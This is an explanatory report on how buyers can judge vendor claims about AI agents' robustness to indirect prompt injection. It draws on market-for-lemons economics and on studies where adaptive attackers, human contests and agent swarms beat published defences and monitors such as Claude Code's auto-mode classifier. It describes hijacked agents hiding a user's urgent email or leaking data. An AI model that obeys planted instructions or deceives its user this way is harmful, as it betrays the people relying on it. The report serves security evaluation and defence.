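# Information asymmetry in vendor claims about AI agents' robustness to prompt injection

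## Prompt injection and why buyers cannot judge security

An AI agent is a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next) connected to tools that let it browse the web, send email or run code. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file. The agent reads them while working and then acts for the attacker instead of its user. Vendors publish figures on how well their agents resist these attacks, but buyers can rarely check these figures, because a robust agent and a weak one work equally well until someone attacks them.

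Information asymmetry occurs when one side of a sale knows more about quality than the other. The standard model, published in 1970, concerned used cars. Since 2001, security researchers have used it to explain why poor security products sell as well as good ones. One critic has responded that sellers of security know as little about its quality as buyers do. The two accounts suggest different remedies, so it matters which one describes the market for AI agents.

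### How the attack works

The definition of an agent is still loose. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, defines an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. The brief separates direct prompt injection, in which the user types the malicious text, from indirect prompt injection, in which the agent retrieves outside material that contains it. A company that buys an agent for its own staff is mostly at risk from indirect prompt injection, so the rest of this report uses "prompt injection" to mean the indirect kind.

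Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a mild example in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* A user asks an email assistant whether anything urgent has come in. The agent calls its email tool, which returns the contents of the inbox as text. One message looks like marketing but contains instructions for the agent to mark another message, about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the agent does both and summarizes the remaining mail. The user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect the assistant.

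Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the marketing email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts the next token from all of it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field and a careless program runs it. Programmers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat the field as data whatever it contains. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes a similar fault in the telephone network, which callers could exploit by whistling tones into a handset. That stopped working in the 1980s, when the phone system moved its control commands to a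 separate channel.

Language models take trusted instructions and untrusted data through the same channel. Developers can train a model to rank its instructions above anything in the data, mark outside text as such, or run a detector over it, and each of these lowers the odds of a successful attack. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. According to *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, nobody knows whether a model with a single channel could in theory be immune. Deployers can get certainty from a structural control, which is a limit enforced outside the model. An agent with no tool for sending mail cannot forward the inbox to a stranger, even if an attacker fools it, but it also cannot send mail for its user. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to keep the tools and make claims about the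 model's resistance, and those claims are about the odds that an attack will succeed.

### What an attack success rate counts

Those odds usually appear as an attack success rate, a name that covers at least three different quantities.

The rate per attempt is the number of successes divided by the number of tries. Dziemian and colleagues used it to score a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% overall, and the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate depends on what counts as a try, because participants could see a model's response before deciding whether to request a verdict. They requested 67,634 verdicts, and dividing the successes by that number gives 12.8%.

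A per-scenario rate is the share of test situations in which the attack succeeds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of this kind by the security company Gray Swan. Its automated attacker, Shade, planted instructions in 85 recorded runs of coding and personal agents. Each run had one attacker objective, and the attack counted as a success if the model carried out that objective.

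The rate after k attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first k tries succeeds, which is how *AutoPI* (2026) defines its main measure. It comes closest to what a buyer wants to know, since nothing stops an attacker from sending a second email. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another, then all k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

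1 − (1 − p)^k.

Even at the competition's best rate, a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^100).

The formula's accuracy depends heavily on its assumptions, and data in *BrowseSafe++* (2026) show that it can err in either direction when they fail. The test covered 1,024 web-browsing tasks and allowed up to 64 attempts on each, starting with a ready-made injection and then revising it in response to the agent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the ready-made injections worked on 0.49% of tasks. At that rate, the formula gives 27% after 64 attempts, but the measured figure was 65%. Against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the ready-made injections worked on 2.05% of tasks, for which the formula gives 73%, but the measured figure was 31%.

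Attackers who learn from their failures push the true figure above what the formula predicts, because their later attempts are better than their first. Differences between scenarios push it below. If attacks always succeed in 2 scenarios out of 100 and never in the other 98, the average success rate is 2% however many attempts the attacker makes. Such differences may explain Sonnet 5's results. It gave way on 41% of tasks where the attacker only wanted to alter the agent's answer, and on 8% of those where the attacker wanted to change something in an application. A buyer who has only a rate per attempt cannot tell which effect is larger.

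*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when two attack success rates can be compared. Its running example is jailbreaking, in which the user tries to make a model comply with harmful requests, but the argument also applies to prompt injection. What a success rate estimates depends on the attacker's goals, resources and information, the rule for counting a success, and how the tester combines repeated tries. Comparing rates that estimate different quantities does not show which system is more robust, however large the samples, just as comparing one medicine's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate does not show which medicine works better.

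The Beam report warns that comparisons between Beam and Claude need caution because Shade had trained against Claude models. Dziemian and colleagues note that their attackers could see the whole conversation and knew the exact action to aim for, which real attackers seldom do, and that each attack was limited to a single turn. The Frontier Model Forum's brief acknowledges that many problems in agent security still lack standard benchmarks. So when one vendor's brochure quotes 0.5% and another's quotes 5%, the gap a buyer sees may reflect a tenfold difference in robustness or a difference in how the vendors counted.

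### Akerlof's market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) examines what happens to a market when buyers cannot tell good products from bad. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. In its background paper for the economics prize that Akerlof shared, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the most important single contribution in its field.

Suppose that half the agents on sale are robust and half are weak. A robust agent is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to supply. A weak one is worth 40 and costs 30. Selling a robust agent therefore creates a gain of 20 for the buyer and seller to share, and selling a weak one creates a gain of 10. If buyers could tell them apart, both kinds would sell.

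Buyers cannot tell robust agents from weak ones. Suppose a robust agent is worth 100 to a buyer, a weak one is worth 40, and each kind makes up half the market. A sensible buyer will offer at most the average, 70. A robust agent costs 80 to supply, so sellers of robust agents leave. Buyers work out that only weak agents remain and cut their offer to 40. Weak sellers still make a profit at that price, and the market settles there. With a hundred sellers of each kind, trade creates 1,000 in value instead of a possible 3,000, and every buyer who would have paid 90 for a robust agent goes without. Economists call this process adverse selection.

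The collapse depends on the share of agents that are robust. If that share is q, buyers offer 40 + 60q, and robust sellers stay if the offer is at least 80, which requires q to be at least two thirds. Akerlof's own version uses cars whose quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At any price p, only owners of cars with quality up to p will sell, so the average car on offer has quality p/2 and is worth three quarters of p to a buyer. As a result, no cars sell at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

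Akerlof's argument depends on the assumptions that sellers know the quality of what they sell, buyers know only the average, and good sellers are free to withdraw. It also depends on there being nothing else, such as a guarantee or a trusted brand, that separates good products from bad. Akerlof lists guarantees, brands and licences as institutions that develop to correct such markets. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand gives cheated customers a way to punish the seller.

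The assumption about the seller's knowledge matters most. Akerlof notes that trade continues if both sides have the same estimates of quality, even inaccurate ones. With the numbers above, sellers who did not know which kind of agent they had would assume an average cost of 55, buyers would offer up to 70, and every agent would sell.

The simple model also treats quality as fixed, as it is for a used car, but a vendor decides how much to spend on making an agent robust. This makes matters worse, because a vendor that will receive 70 either way can stay in the market and save 50 by supplying a weak agent.

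### Security products as lemons

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, brought the lemons model into computer security. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), he argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does. He said problems arise wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when it fails. He used the model to explain why poor products beat good ones even where vendors compete. In his account, the problem is made worse because the manager who chooses a product often does not bear the loss either, and buys from a big name because nobody gets dismissed for that.

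*How Security Companies Sucker Us With Lemons* (Schneier, 2007) describes the Secustick, a USB memory stick that was supposed to erase itself after too many wrong passwords. Its maker said that French intelligence had approved it and that many militaries and banks used it. The Dutch site Tweakers.net took it apart and found that it had no self-destruct feature, that anyone could bypass the password check, and that the data was not encrypted. Schneier's remark about a rival encrypted drive that Kingston had just sent him is more telling for the lemons argument. Kingston advertised the same encryption algorithms and made the same claims, and Schneier, an expert on encryption, could not say whether its drive was any better.

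Leichter (2007), in a mailing list post titled *interesting paper on the economics of security*, quotes an objection to the comparison with used cars. The objection is that the information asymmetry arises because every used car is unique, whereas security products come in identical copies. One competent test of a Secustick, a memory stick, therefore showed everyone what all Secusticks were like. The objection is weaker for agents, because a vendor can replace the model without changing the product name. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026), a conceptual paper on agents that hire other agents, treats this drift as part of the problem, because evidence about last month's version goes out of date without the buyer noticing.

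Buyers of security products are in a worse position than Akerlof's car buyer, who learns after some months whether the car is a lemon, because they may never find out how good the product is. Economists call a product a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it; certain medical treatments and car repairs are the usual examples. A year without a known incident may mean that the agent resisted every attack, that nobody attacked, or that an attack succeeded and left no trace. The email assistant above is an example of the last case. In nearly all scenarios in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply to the user gave no sign of it. A buyer's own experience is therefore a poor guide to quality, and so is the experience of other customers. In a survey of security economics, Anderson and Moore conclude that developers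 get no reward for strengthening their code when most users cannot tell good security from bad.

### Sellers who do not know either

Ian Grigg, a financial cryptographer, thought that the borrowing had gone wrong at its first step. That buyers are ignorant does not show that sellers are informed. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, sorts markets by who knows the quality of the goods:

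| | Buyer knows | Buyer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows** | Ordinary efficient markets | Lemons (used cars) |
| **Seller does not know** | "Limes" (insurance, where customers know their own risks) | Silver bullets (security) |

Grigg's example is a burglar alarm. The owner can check that it arms and beeps, but neither the owner nor the shop that sold it can find out whether it prevents burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it proves little, since the hired burglar may be incompetent, unrepresentative or dishonest about the result. Even a real burglary is weak evidence about the next one, because the next burglar will look for whatever gap the last one missed. Crash-test laboratories don't have this problem, since they face no opponent who studies their procedure.

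Grigg argues that purchasers in such a market protect themselves from blame. A firm that suffers a breach despite owning every product its competitors own can call it bad luck, while a firm that chose differently has to explain its choice. Companies therefore converge on a common list of products, which they call best practice, and have little reason to remove anything from it.

The argument's weak point is its evidence about sellers, which Grigg admits is anecdotal. It consists of a few quotations from practitioners and the observation that vendors' contracts disclaim what their marketing promises. An informed, cynical seller would be as likely to write such a disclaimer as an ignorant one. Two years later, *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) returned to the dispute with a survey in which nearly all companies rated their security controls as equally effective, although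 the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The post concedes that this does not settle the argument. The survey shows that buyers are uninformed, which both sides had accepted from the start.

Anderson, oddly, offers better support for Grigg. He describes a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for 10,000,000 hours a year finds thousands, but probably not that one. Anderson put the defender's chance of finding it within a year at 10%, but the figures as stated give about 1%, which strengthens the point. A vendor can do ten thousand times as much testing as its attackers and still not know what they will try.

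In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research reached a related conclusion through logic (Herley, 2016). People can observe a system failing, but they can never observe that it will not fail in the future. A claim that some measure is necessary for security therefore cannot be refuted, because that would require showing that a system without the measure is secure. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the claim that stronger passwords are necessary. A claim that a measure is sufficient can be refuted by one successful attack on a system that has it.

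Vendors of agents and of protective add-ons make both sorts of claim. No test can refute "Without our filter your agent is not safe", whereas a single email that gets through refutes "Our filter stops prompt injection". David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. Herley would accept the weaker claim that a filter reduces the risk as testable if the vendor states the conditions under which the filter should make an observable difference. For prompt injection, that means naming the scenarios, the attacker and the number of attempts. Vendors have a commercial incentive not to be this specific, since a vague claim is harder to refute. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that claims of security should improve as mathematical conjectures do, one counterexample at a time. That requires people who look for counterexamples and are free to publish them,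 and a vendor may not want either the search or the publication.

Either account could fit prompt injection, as the results in *BrowseSafe++* illustrate. Ready-made injections succeeded on 0.59% of tasks against Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and on 2.05% against Sonnet 5, so Kimi K2 looked more robust. Under an adaptive attack, which is revised in response to how the particular defence behaves, the figures after up to 64 attempts were 95% for Kimi K2 and 31% for Sonnet 5. A buyer who sees a vendor advertise the 0.59% cannot tell whether the vendor also ran the adaptive attack. If it ran only the fixed list, it has misled itself along with its customers, as in Grigg's account. If it also ran the adaptive attack and withheld the result, this is a lemons market.

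The two accounts therefore apply to different things a buyer wants to know. A vendor knows which tests it ran, which results it left out, what it spent on defence and what incidents its customers reported. This is private information about how its agent compares with others, and Akerlof's model fits it well. No vendor knows what attacks will be invented in the future, so any promise about them is a silver bullet. Disclosure rules can reveal the private information but can't help with unknown attacks. For those, buyers and vendors can pay for more and better attacks in testing, or rely on structural controls that hold even if the model fails.

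Trade in AI agents is not shrinking, although the lemons model, taken literally, predicts that it should. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 62% of organisations were experimenting with agents. Adverse selection could still be present, because people buy agents for the work they do, and security is one property among many. Vendors would then spend too little on robustness while sales boom, which is much harder to see from outside than a shrinking market.

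### Signals, screening and moral hazard

Economists who followed Akerlof studied ways to close the information gap between sellers and buyers. One is a signal, an action that shows quality because it is harder or more expensive for a bad seller than for a good one. In Michael Spence's original example, an employer can learn something about a worker from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find the degree easier to obtain. A weak vendor can easily publish a low attack success rate on a test of its own choosing, so the figure signals little. An open offer to pay for every successful injection is a stronger signal because it would ruin a weak vendor and cost a robust one little. In Mittal's account of agents, honest advertising becomes the best policy once the cost of keeping up a false claim exceeds the gain from making it.

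In screening, the uninformed party sets a test or a choice that makes the informed party reveal what it knows. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz studied insurers that offer a fixed amount of cover at each price, so that careful and reckless customers pick different contracts. A company buying an agent can screen by attacking it during a trial, or by asking the vendor to accept a contract that only a confident vendor would sign. Good trials are expensive, and Grigg's doubt about the hired burglar applies fully to them.

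Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. Unlike adverse selection, which concerns hidden quality, it concerns conduct, and it would persist even if everyone could see exactly how robust each agent was. When a hijacked agent leaks a deployer's customer records, the customers and the deployer suffer first, and a vendor that bears none of the loss has little reason to spend more on defence. Deployers can also become less careful. According to the Frontier Model Forum's brief, the damage from a failed agent grows with the permissions its user has granted, but a deployer who expects the vendor or an insurer to pay has less reason to restrict the agent's access to sensitive files such as payroll records.

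## Twelve published defences retested by adaptive attackers

Most developers of defences against prompt injection have tested them on a static attack set, a fixed list of attacks written without knowledge of the defence. Real attackers can change their approach when an attempt fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attacks that adapt in this way. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

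The fourteen authors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete to sell agents. They picked defences that used a wide range of techniques, from adding a sentence to the prompt to retraining the model. The twelve are not a random sample, so the result does not show what share of all defences would fail.

### The defences and the attackers

Ten of the defences targeted prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, targeted jailbreaks. Google's Model Armor was the only proprietary product. Meta and the security company Protect AI had each released a detector, and the rest were research methods.

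| Defence | Origin | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Research | Marks untrusted text in the prompt | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Research | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Research | Adds optimised protective text to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Research | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
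| StruQ | Research | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Research, with Meta | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI detector | Security company | Flags suspicious text | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Meta | Flags suspicious text | 94% |
| PIGuard | Research | Flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Model Armor | Google product | Flags suspicious text | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Research | Checks whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
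| MELON | Research | Runs the agent again on a dummy task and looks for the same tool calls | 95% |

These rates come from different benchmarks and attackers, so they do not rank the defences against one another.

Every attack followed the same loop of proposing text, scoring how the defended system responded, and revising the most promising candidates. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change. The team considered them unreliable and used them only on RPO. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that come closer to working. In the search method, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another grades the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries to the target. The last method was a contest in which over 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

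These attackers had advantages that a stranger sending an email would lack. For example, the search program could see the detectors' confidence scores. As security researchers usually do, Nasr and colleagues assumed a well-resourced attacker who knows how the defence works, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break it, not how much effort that would take. That knowledge helped against MELON but was not essential, since search succeeded 76% of the time without it and 95% with it.

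### How a weak defence scores zero

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the twelve defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks that includes a static attack. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no defence, the static attack never succeeded, while the search method succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A vendor could therefore add almost any filter to GPT-5 Mini and truthfully report a 0% success rate for the static attack. With Protect AI's detector added, the static attack's success rate was 0%, but the search method succeeded in 81% of scenarios, slightly more than without the detector.

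PIGuard did best of the detectors. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it cut the search method's success rate from 100% to 71% and raised the median number of queries a successful attack needed from 13 to 46. But the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%. Few buyers would accept an agent that fails at most of its work, and a vendor that loosened the filter to fix this might lose the protection.

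Nasr and colleagues compared human contestants with the search program on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. Most human submissions still failed, and in one challenge, which paired GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% to 0.3% worked. A vendor could have quoted that figure accurately even though contestants had beaten the challenge.

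These results favour Grigg's account of the security market, in which sellers are as ignorant as buyers. Most of the developers were researchers who appear to have believed their own figures, since they would probably not have published their methods for others to examine if they had known their defences were weak. The evidence is weaker for commercial vendors, because only one of the twelve defences was a proprietary product and nobody outside Google knows what tests Google had run on it.

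The gap persisted in 2026 even with a much less privileged attacker. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with a program that saw only whether its attacks succeeded and had six rounds to improve them. On OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% under the static attack to 28%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the program reached only 4.6%. Two of the paper's authors had helped to develop PIGuard, so they had no obvious interest in making it look bad.

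PIGuard's protection also depended on what users asked for. On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 17% of the time when the user requested a specific action, such as a change of address, and gave all its details, but 54% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever was on a to-do list at some web address. An injection on such a list can look like one more item, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands may miss it. People buy agents largely to delegate in this way, so a test made up of precise requests will understate the risk they face.

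### What the Gray Swan competition's percentages hide

The attackers were also people in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Gray Swan ran it, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, co-wrote the paper. Anthropic proposed the competition, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and OpenAI commented on the paper.

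Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. No Google employee is among the authors, but the organisers guarded against bias by hiding the models' names from participants and shuffling their order. Amazon helped to design scenarios, yet when Gray Swan replayed a selection of successful attacks on every model, 51% of them worked on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

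The denominator is a bigger problem for buyers. The 0.5% is a share of about 12,000 attempts, many of them made by people with little skill or while they were still developing an idea. Dziemian and colleagues also counted results by scenario, excluding four from a preliminary round. Participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the remaining 37 scenarios, or 35%, and beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable as Opus per attempt, but only about three times as vulnerable per scenario. The per-scenario comparison matters more to a company worried about one determined attacker.

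Other choices could have made the models look worse than the products built on them. Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off the filters some run by default, and most models ran without the extended reasoning they can do before answering. The organisers also scored each attack on a single run, and some successful attacks failed when repeated.

After the competition, each developer received the successful attacks on its own models, and the two government institutes received the full set. The public received 95 attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen model but on no closed model. Gray Swan had good reason not to publish thousands of working attacks, and it offers to run the full set on request. Even so, Anthropic learned exactly which texts had worked against Opus 4.5, while its customers learned only the attacks' success rate.

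### Google DeepMind's swarm of attackers

By mid-2025, static attacks no longer worked on the leading models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports that human-written attacks have almost stopped working too. Fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's arena succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. A benchmark is saturated when scores on it are so good that it no longer separates one model from another. Saturation can mean that models have become robust or that the attacks are old. Attacks once written adaptively become a static set when someone saves them and replays them on a new model.

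Kurakin and colleagues built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and a leaderboard of their best attempts. Each agent may test 20 candidate attacks per scenario, for a total of 320 queries. In one of the 100 synthetic scenarios, a user asks for help with booking a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the model record made-up blood pressure readings. An attack counts only if the model calls the intended tool with almost exactly the intended details.

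The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the attacker in 87% of scenarios at 150 queries and in 66% at the full budget. At the full budget, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10% of scenarios, and three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) resisted in 1% each.

Argon also powered the attacking agents. When the researchers used three older Gemini models as attackers instead, Argon resisted in every scenario at 150 queries. A tester with only those attackers would have reported an attack success rate of zero. A robustness figure can therefore go out of date when a better attacking model comes out, even if the product hasn't changed.

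The figures do not directly measure the risk to Google's customers. The researchers switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model, and they chose harmless goals so they could test whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source separately from whether it recognises danger. A model that will log a false blood pressure reading might still refuse to email a password to a stranger. But an attacker may be able to combine steps that each look harmless into a harmful result.

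One smaller test left Google's outside defences on. Against Gemini 3.6 Flash, a version of the swarm succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. In the main test, attacks on the same model succeeded in 99% of scenarios. The smaller test also used a weaker attacker, fewer queries and different goals, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the outside defences.

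Google DeepMind deserves some credit for publishing a 34% failure rate for its own flagship model. The test included no model from OpenAI or Anthropic, so customers cannot tell whether a rival would have done better. They may well compare the 34% with a rival's near-zero result on an easier test and buy from the rival. As long as buyers compare figures this way, vendors lose sales by publishing results from harder tests, and adverse selection leads weak tests to displace strong ones.

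### Defences that held up

Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences because their attack was bound to fail against it in most scenarios. The best-known example is CaMeL, which splits the agent into two models. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a planning model writes a short program specifying which tools the agent will use. A separate, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot change the program. An injected email can therefore corrupt the information the agent works with, but it cannot add a step such as forwarding the inbox. Progent, another structural control, checks every tool call against a list of permitted actions.

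Such defences did comparatively well in 2026. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL was the most effective overall of the ten they compared, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models. Progent and two related systems, DRIFT and ROPE, kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of request, including the vague ones that had defeated the filters. ROPE has the same lead author as this study, so someone else needs to reproduce that result.

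Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent with an adaptive attack, using a small open-weight model as the agent. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence and 4.2% with Progent. The adaptive attack did no better against Progent, succeeding 2.6% of the time. But it was a single handwritten template, and they suspect that making the injection sound harmless to Progent also made it less persuasive to the agent. Under the standard attack, Progent cut the share of user tasks completed from 45% to 27%, and it required about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle.

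In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a model's instructions and had an attacking program try to extract them by direct prompt injection. Every defence that relied on the model's own judgement failed within 300 rounds of ten attacks, including some that had looked strong after 25 rounds. An output filter, which blocks any reply containing text from the instructions, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

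That zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Deep and colleagues detected leaks by searching replies for the secrets and for phrases from the instructions, which is nearly the same check that the filter performs. They acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss paraphrased leaks and encoded ones, such as a secret spelled backwards. Several of them work for Swept AI, a testing company that the paper recommends.

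The tests of CaMeL and Progent also used agents with a separate tool for each job, such as sending an email or making a payment. Many coding agents type commands into a shell, a single tool that can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around agents that do everything through a shell. A rule that lets an agent send messages but not payments is easy to write when each action has its own tool, but much harder when both are shell commands. Good results on AgentDojo may therefore not carry over to agents that work through a shell.

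### Why structural claims are easier to check

A vendor's claim that its model ignores malicious instructions covers every text that anyone might write, so a buyer can test a few thousand texts and learn little about the next one. The claim that an agent cannot send email outside the company is narrower, because it concerns software with a limited number of settings.

The buyer can test the second claim without inventing an attack. An engineer stands in for a model that an attacker has completely fooled, and instructs the software to send an email to an outside address. If the software blocks that instruction, it will also block it when it comes from the model, however the attacker fooled the model. This avoids Grigg's objection to the hired burglar, because the result does not depend on the tester's skill at fooling the model. It also meets Herley's standard, since one email that gets out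 refutes the claim.

Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which set three conditions for a mechanism that guards access to a system. The system must consult the mechanism on every action, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. Buyers can ask a vendor whether every tool call passes through the check, whether the agent can edit its own permissions, and whether the check is a short set of rules or another language model. Progent partly fails the third condition because a language model writes its rules and updates them as the agent works.

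Passing all three shows only that the software enforces its rules, and the rules may not cover the harm the buyer fears. The email assistant that hides a message about a deadline uses only the permissions it needs for its job. A limit on actions also cannot stop an injected document from producing a misleading summary. Some useful tasks require the agent to act on what it reads, such as adding a meeting to the calendar when an email proposes one. In such cases, CaMeL asks the user to approve the action, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that attackers can target the user's judgement too and that people tire of approving things. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated ways to leak information through it indirectly.

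### What a near-zero figure supports

A near-zero attack success rate on a static attack set means that the agent resists known attacks when the attacker does not revise them. This has some value, since many attackers make little effort, and Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors for stopping unsophisticated attacks. Before crediting the defence, a buyer should ask how the same model scores without it and how much ordinary work the agent still completes. Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, at 3.2%, because a spending limit had cut its runs short. They warn against reading that figure as robustness.

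A near-zero success rate per attempt in a human contest means that the typical attempt by the typical participant fails. Someone may still have beaten the agent in a third of the scenarios, as happened with Opus 4.5, or in all of them. The share of scenarios that nobody beat is more useful, provided that skilled people spent time on each one.

An adaptive test that finds almost nothing is the best evidence available about a model's behaviour, but only for the attacker and budget tested. Even adaptive tests can miss weaknesses. Ma and colleagues recall that in 2020 researchers broke thirteen defences for image-recognition systems whose developers had already used adaptive tests. A buyer needs to know which model did the attacking, how many queries it had, what it could see, and whether the vendor tested the product on sale or only the model inside it. The software around the model can change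 the result a great deal. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed attacks that had worked in one agent program against the same models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding tools, only 22% still worked. Attacks developed for those tools from the start might have done better.

Unlike the other tests, one in which no attack gets past a structural control can justify a belief about attacks that nobody has invented yet. That belief is only that the agent will not take the forbidden action while the control works as designed and the settings stay the same. A buyer who needs the agent to take that action as part of its job still has to rely on the model.

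## Claude Code's auto mode: zero successes in 720 attempts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files and web pages, edits programs and runs commands on its user's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval before each command or change. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing those requests with an automated check called auto mode. It cited a commissioned test in support of the change, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded. Later that month, a researcher reported an attack that worked in most of his runs, and Anthropic reportedly told him that auto mode was not a security guarantee.

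### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the feature as a research preview in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) stated that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later release extended this to every plan.

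Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from March, describes two layers. The first is a probe that scans whatever the agent reads. If a web page or file looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning before the agent sees the text. The second is a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each risky action before it runs. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the web page or file, so an attacker cannot use the page to persuade it. Some actions skip the classifier, including edits to files inside the user's project. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

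Auto mode is therefore not a structural control. A model decides whether an action goes ahead, and models make mistakes.

### The test by Trajectory Labs

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a security startup, to attack two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios it had kept from Anthropic and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts per model. An attempt succeeded if, outside the test, it would have led to an irreversible and harmful action, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. An injection that only distorted the agent's answer would not have counted.

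| | No check | Vendor's own check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% (average) | 0% (auto mode) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% (Auto-review) |

The Codex percentages correspond to 137 and 42 successes out of 720. The 0.09% rate is consistent with two successes in 2,160 attempts, if each of the three Claude models was tested with all 720 attempts.

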